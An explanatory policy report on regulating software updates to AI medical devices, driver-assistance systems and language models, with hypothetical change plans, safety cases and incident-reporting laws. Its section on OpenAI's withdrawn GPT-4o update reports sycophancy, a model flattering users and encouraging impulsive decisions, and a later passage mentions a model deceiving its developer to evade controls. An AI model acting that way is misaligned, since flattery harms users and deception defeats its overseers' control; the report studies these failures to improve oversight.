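Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had plans for changes, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Use may be growing. A count by the consultancy Innolitics, *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), found that 12 of 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026 referred to one.

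The public can usually see only a summary of a plan. About 72 percent of the summaries that Dabek's team examined covered all four elements it looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the company would notify users. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* gave the summaries for 34 radiology devices an average score of five on an eight-point scale. None of these summaries described continuous monitoring of the device's performance or the decline in accuracy that would trigger retraining.

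Neither study measured how many updates companies had released under their plans or whether those updates had helped patients. A company does not need a new authorisation for such updates and records them in its own files, so outsiders cannot easily count them. *AEGIS* adds that FDA's database of harmful events does not capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because companies do not have to report it. The plans are sensible, but there is little evidence yet that they keep devices safe.

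### What a plan for driver assistance might look like

NHTSA does not authorise driver-assistance systems, so Congress would have to give it new powers before it could approve plans for changing them. The following hypothetical plan would let a company retrain a system like FSD to run fewer red lights.

| Part of the plan | Condition |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the network on more recordings of traffic lights |
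| Outside the plan | New types of road, different sensors, weaker driver monitoring, different alerts |
| Target | At least 30 percent fewer red-light violations than the current version, in 20,000 scenarios that an independent laboratory keeps secret |
| Regression tests | On 50 other behaviours, such as yielding to cyclists, no significant increase in failures over the current version or the one NHTSA first approved |
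| Staged rollout | A random 1 percent of cars for a week, then 10 percent for a week, then all |
| Stopping thresholds | Pause if drivers intervene 10 percent more often than on the old version, or if the 10 percent group has nine airbag crashes in its week |
| Rollback | Return all cars to the previous version within 24 hours |
| Disclosure | Give NHTSA the test results and the crashes and miles on each version, and tell owners what changed |

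Parts of this approach would work well. Tesla could not have removed the chime from a visibility alert, or let drivers text in some traffic, without going back to the regulator. NHTSA would also have the mileage driven on each software version, which it has not asked for in its investigations.

The rollout would reveal some problems quickly. At 29 million miles a day for the whole fleet, 1 percent of cars would drive about two million miles in a week. If drivers intervene once every thousand miles, that is about 2,000 interventions. This is enough to detect a 10 percent rise in the rate, though a change in interventions is hard to interpret.

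Crashes are a much weaker check. The 10 percent group would drive about 20 million miles in its week and have about four airbag crashes. If the new version were no more dangerous than the old one, the group would reach nine crashes only about 2 percent of the time. But if the new version doubled the crash rate, the group would have fewer than nine crashes 58 percent of the time, and the company would send the update to everyone. A lower threshold would catch more bad versions but also stop more good ones. The two-week rollout would also be longer than the typical gap between Tesla's versions in autumn 2026.

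### Where the plan breaks down

The regression tests are the weakest part of the plan if the system is a single end-to-end network. In its guidance, FDA asks companies that retrain only some parts of their software how they will protect the others, but a single network has no separate parts. Retraining it on traffic lights could also change how the car responds to cyclists, railway crossings or a police officer directing traffic.

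The company would therefore have to test everything that matters, and nobody can write a complete list. The invented plan covers only the 50 behaviours that somebody thought of. A plan for the Waymo update would have caught the school-bus fault only if it included a test with stopped school buses.

A longer list of tests makes a harmless update more likely to fail one by chance. If each of 50 independent tests has a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing a version that is no worse than the old one, such a version would fail at least one test 92 percent of the time. The company could make each test harder to fail, but the tests would then miss more real faults unless the company ran many more scenarios.

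Recorded data are also less useful for testing driving software than for testing software that reads medical scans. A scan stays the same whichever program reads it, so Fibresolve's maker could give both versions identical images. If a new version of FSD brakes earlier than the old one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened, because the car behind would have braked too. Engineers then need a simulator to predict how other people would react, and its predictions may be wrong.

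A regulator could still approve plans for narrower changes, such as correcting maps or adjusting the cut-off score for a fog warning within set limits. For a retrained network, a plan could specify a minimum set of tests and a safe way to release the software. But passing those tests would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for a medical device with one narrow task.

### Safety cases and audited safety management

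Instead of listing tests, a regulator could require a company to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its whole system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

A safety case for FSD might start with the claim that a car using it under a driver's supervision is no more dangerous than a manually driven one. That claim depends on narrower ones, for example that the software rarely misses a red light and that drivers nearly always notice when it does. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results or studies of drivers' eye movements. Writing the argument down makes it easier to find a weak assumption. In a safety case, Tesla would have had to defend the claim that a slight force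 on the steering wheel meant the driver was watching the road.

UL 4600, a safety-case standard for autonomous products, deals with change by having companies monitor their claims after release. Koopman, who criticised Tesla's safety statistics, led the work on it. If a safety case assumes that drivers correct 99 percent of missed red lights, and data from the cars show that they correct 95 percent, the company has to revisit its argument even if nobody has crashed. An update can also make evidence out of date, and after Tesla retrains an end-to-end network, most of the evidence about how the car drives is out of date.

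A company might write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed the hazard, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. An independent assessor can challenge such assumptions, but only with enough expertise and access.

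A safety management system sets out who is responsible for safety, how staff report hazards, who can stop a release, and how the company checks that a fix worked. The US has required airlines to have one since 2018. An auditor who cannot interpret a neural network can still ask who approved the removal of an alert and what evidence that person had. But a company can follow good procedures and release an unsafe version, so an audit is a poor substitute for testing the software.

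### What federal proposals would require

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a programme called AV STEP for companies operating vehicles with automated driving systems. Independent assessors would review each applicant's safety case and safety management system. NHTSA could set conditions on how the vehicles operate and require regular reports. Participation would be voluntary, so a company with weak evidence could stay out.

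A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require safety cases for automated driving systems. It would also let each manufacturer deploy up to 90,000 vehicles a year that do not meet all existing standards, such as those written for cars with human controls. The current limit is 2,500.

The administration is working on further rules. It wants safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July. It is also removing requirements that assume a human driver, and Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal to let highly automated cars omit brake pedals.

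| Proposal | Level 2 systems | Software updates | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV STEP | Not covered | Assessors review how the company manages changes | No final rule appears to have followed |
| SELF DRIVE Act safety cases | Not covered | No federal approval of each version | Does not appear to have become law |
| Rules on automated vehicles' behaviour | Aimed at autonomous vehicles | Would depend on the text | In development in July |
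| Brake-pedal proposal | Not covered | Concerns the car's controls, not its driving software | Proposed in June |

None of these would require a safety case for FSD in customers' cars. Robotaxis have no driver to correct a mistake, which is a reason to be stricter with them. But far more people use driver assistance, and a robotaxi company can keep its cars off a dangerous road more easily than Tesla can control where its customers drive.

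A rule for robotaxis might still affect private cars. If Musk is right that version 15 of FSD runs in both, the rule would require Tesla to produce evidence about that version before using it without a driver. Some of that evidence, such as how often the software misses red lights, would also apply to private cars. Tesla would need separate evidence about whether its customers notice the mistakes.

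### Plans for products built on language models

Medical regulators are already considering how to regulate products that use large language models, which can give different answers to the same question. In February 2026 Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop with companies, clinicians and other experts. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which is not agency policy, records their views on a tool that summarises patients' notes. They thought a change plan could probably cover small changes to the model's instructions, but usually not a switch to a different version of the underlying model. A retrained end-to-end driving network seems closer to a new model than to a change in instructions.

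The participants also thought a plan should exclude any change the company could not monitor properly and should specify when to return to an earlier version. They warned that clinicians may check summaries less carefully as they come to trust the tool, much as drivers do with Autopilot. If that happens, the product becomes more dangerous even though its software has not changed.

Many companies that build such products do not control the underlying model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a device may change because another company updates the model it depends on. The device maker's plan helps little if the model's developer replaces the model without warning. A contract could require notice and continued access to the old version while the device maker tests the new one.

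FDA asked for comments on these problems in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as a discussion paper, not a proposal for new policy. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, doubts that FDA will readily make that trade, because it has been reluctant before.

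Companies increasingly use one AI model to judge another's answers, which makes it cheaper to test every update. But the judge may miss the same errors as the model it is testing. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges. In 13 of those studies, no human expert checked the judge. The paper also notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standard for how accurate such a judge must be.

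### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a candid account of the company's mistakes. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had carried out four kinds of check before release:

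| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results, but no specific test for sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | These mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide |
| Trial with a small share of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

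OpenAI gave more weight to the trial than to the experts' doubts, and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call". The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being flattered. Waiting for more users to try it would not have helped, because the trial would still have measured whether they liked the answers.

OpenAI's rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from users' feedback and its own data that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

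A good change plan could have prevented this even if no one had predicted the exact failure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models had a section against sycophancy. If a plan had required a test for every rule in that document, OpenAI would have had to measure sycophancy before release. The plan could also have required the company to investigate the experts' concerns before going ahead.

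OpenAI did not have to tell a regulator about the update, the problem or the rollback. It had not announced the update to users in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Afterwards it promised to announce even small updates, explain their known limitations, and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour. These commitments were voluntary, and the company could change them.

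### What the law now requires

The EU and California have since imposed duties on developers of powerful AI models. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, but cars largely stay under the type-approval rules.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most powerful general-purpose models | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a change | New assessment if the modification is "substantial" | Keep documentation and risk assessments up to date | Publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model |
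| After an incident | Report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone dies and 2 in some other cases | Report a serious incident without undue delay | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whom to tell | National authorities | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if lives are in danger |
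| In force | Due in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay of at least a year | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Since January 2026 |

The EU's rules for high-risk AI also allow a version of a change plan. A company does not need a new assessment for changes that it defined in advance and included in the original one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be. A very broad description could therefore permit almost any change. The EU is also considering change plans in its separate law on medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that these plans would cover only changes a company can foresee when it applies, and that changes to innovative AI are often hard to foresee.

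SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies must report "critical safety incidents," which include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives the company to get around its controls, and this materially increases catastrophic risk, the company must report it even if nobody has been harmed.

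If OpenAI released the same GPT-4o update today, it would probably still not have to report the sycophancy as an incident in California. In the EU, a "serious incident" involves harm such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights, so sycophancy alone would not count. If the model's advice led to someone's death, OpenAI would have to report it, but it would first have to learn of the death and connect it to the model.

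The duty to publish a report on a "substantially modified" model might not have helped either. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it could have decided that the duty did not apply. Carmakers similarly decide for themselves whether an update affects an approval. A company is most likely to misjudge this when it has not noticed what the update changed, which is also when an outside check would be most useful.

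### Why AI harms are harder to count than crashes

NHTSA's crash-reporting order depends on events that are easy to recognise, such as an airbag deploying. Each car has an identification number, and states register cars and their owners, so a manufacturer can find the people affected by a recall. Investigators can examine the road and the wreck.

Harm from a chatbot is often private and gradual. Suppose an update leads one user in 100,000 to make a seriously harmful decision, such as stopping a necessary medicine. With 500 million weekly users, that is 5,000 people. Most would not know the model had changed, and a doctor treating one of them would have no reason to ask which version the patient had used. A trial of the update on 1 percent of users would include about 50 of these people, but the company would miss them if it counted only thumbs-up ratings.

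There is also no register of the products that use a particular model. A developer knows which companies pay for access, but may not know what each has built or who uses it. If the developer releases the model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot update or withdraw the copies, so it could not do a rollback like the one that took OpenAI a day.

A developer that runs models on its own servers can more easily than a carmaker record which version gave each answer, count how much people use it, and return everyone to an earlier version without waiting for them to install anything. With so many users, it can also detect even a small change in a behaviour, provided it has decided to measure that behaviour. Tesla can easily identify crashes that deploy airbags, but they are rare, which makes small changes in their rate hard to detect.

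A rule for AI could therefore require developers to report events they can observe directly, such as withdrawing an update because of the model's behaviour, without waiting for proof of injury. In April 2025 OpenAI did not know how many people the new version had harmed, but it knew when and why it had withdrawn the update.
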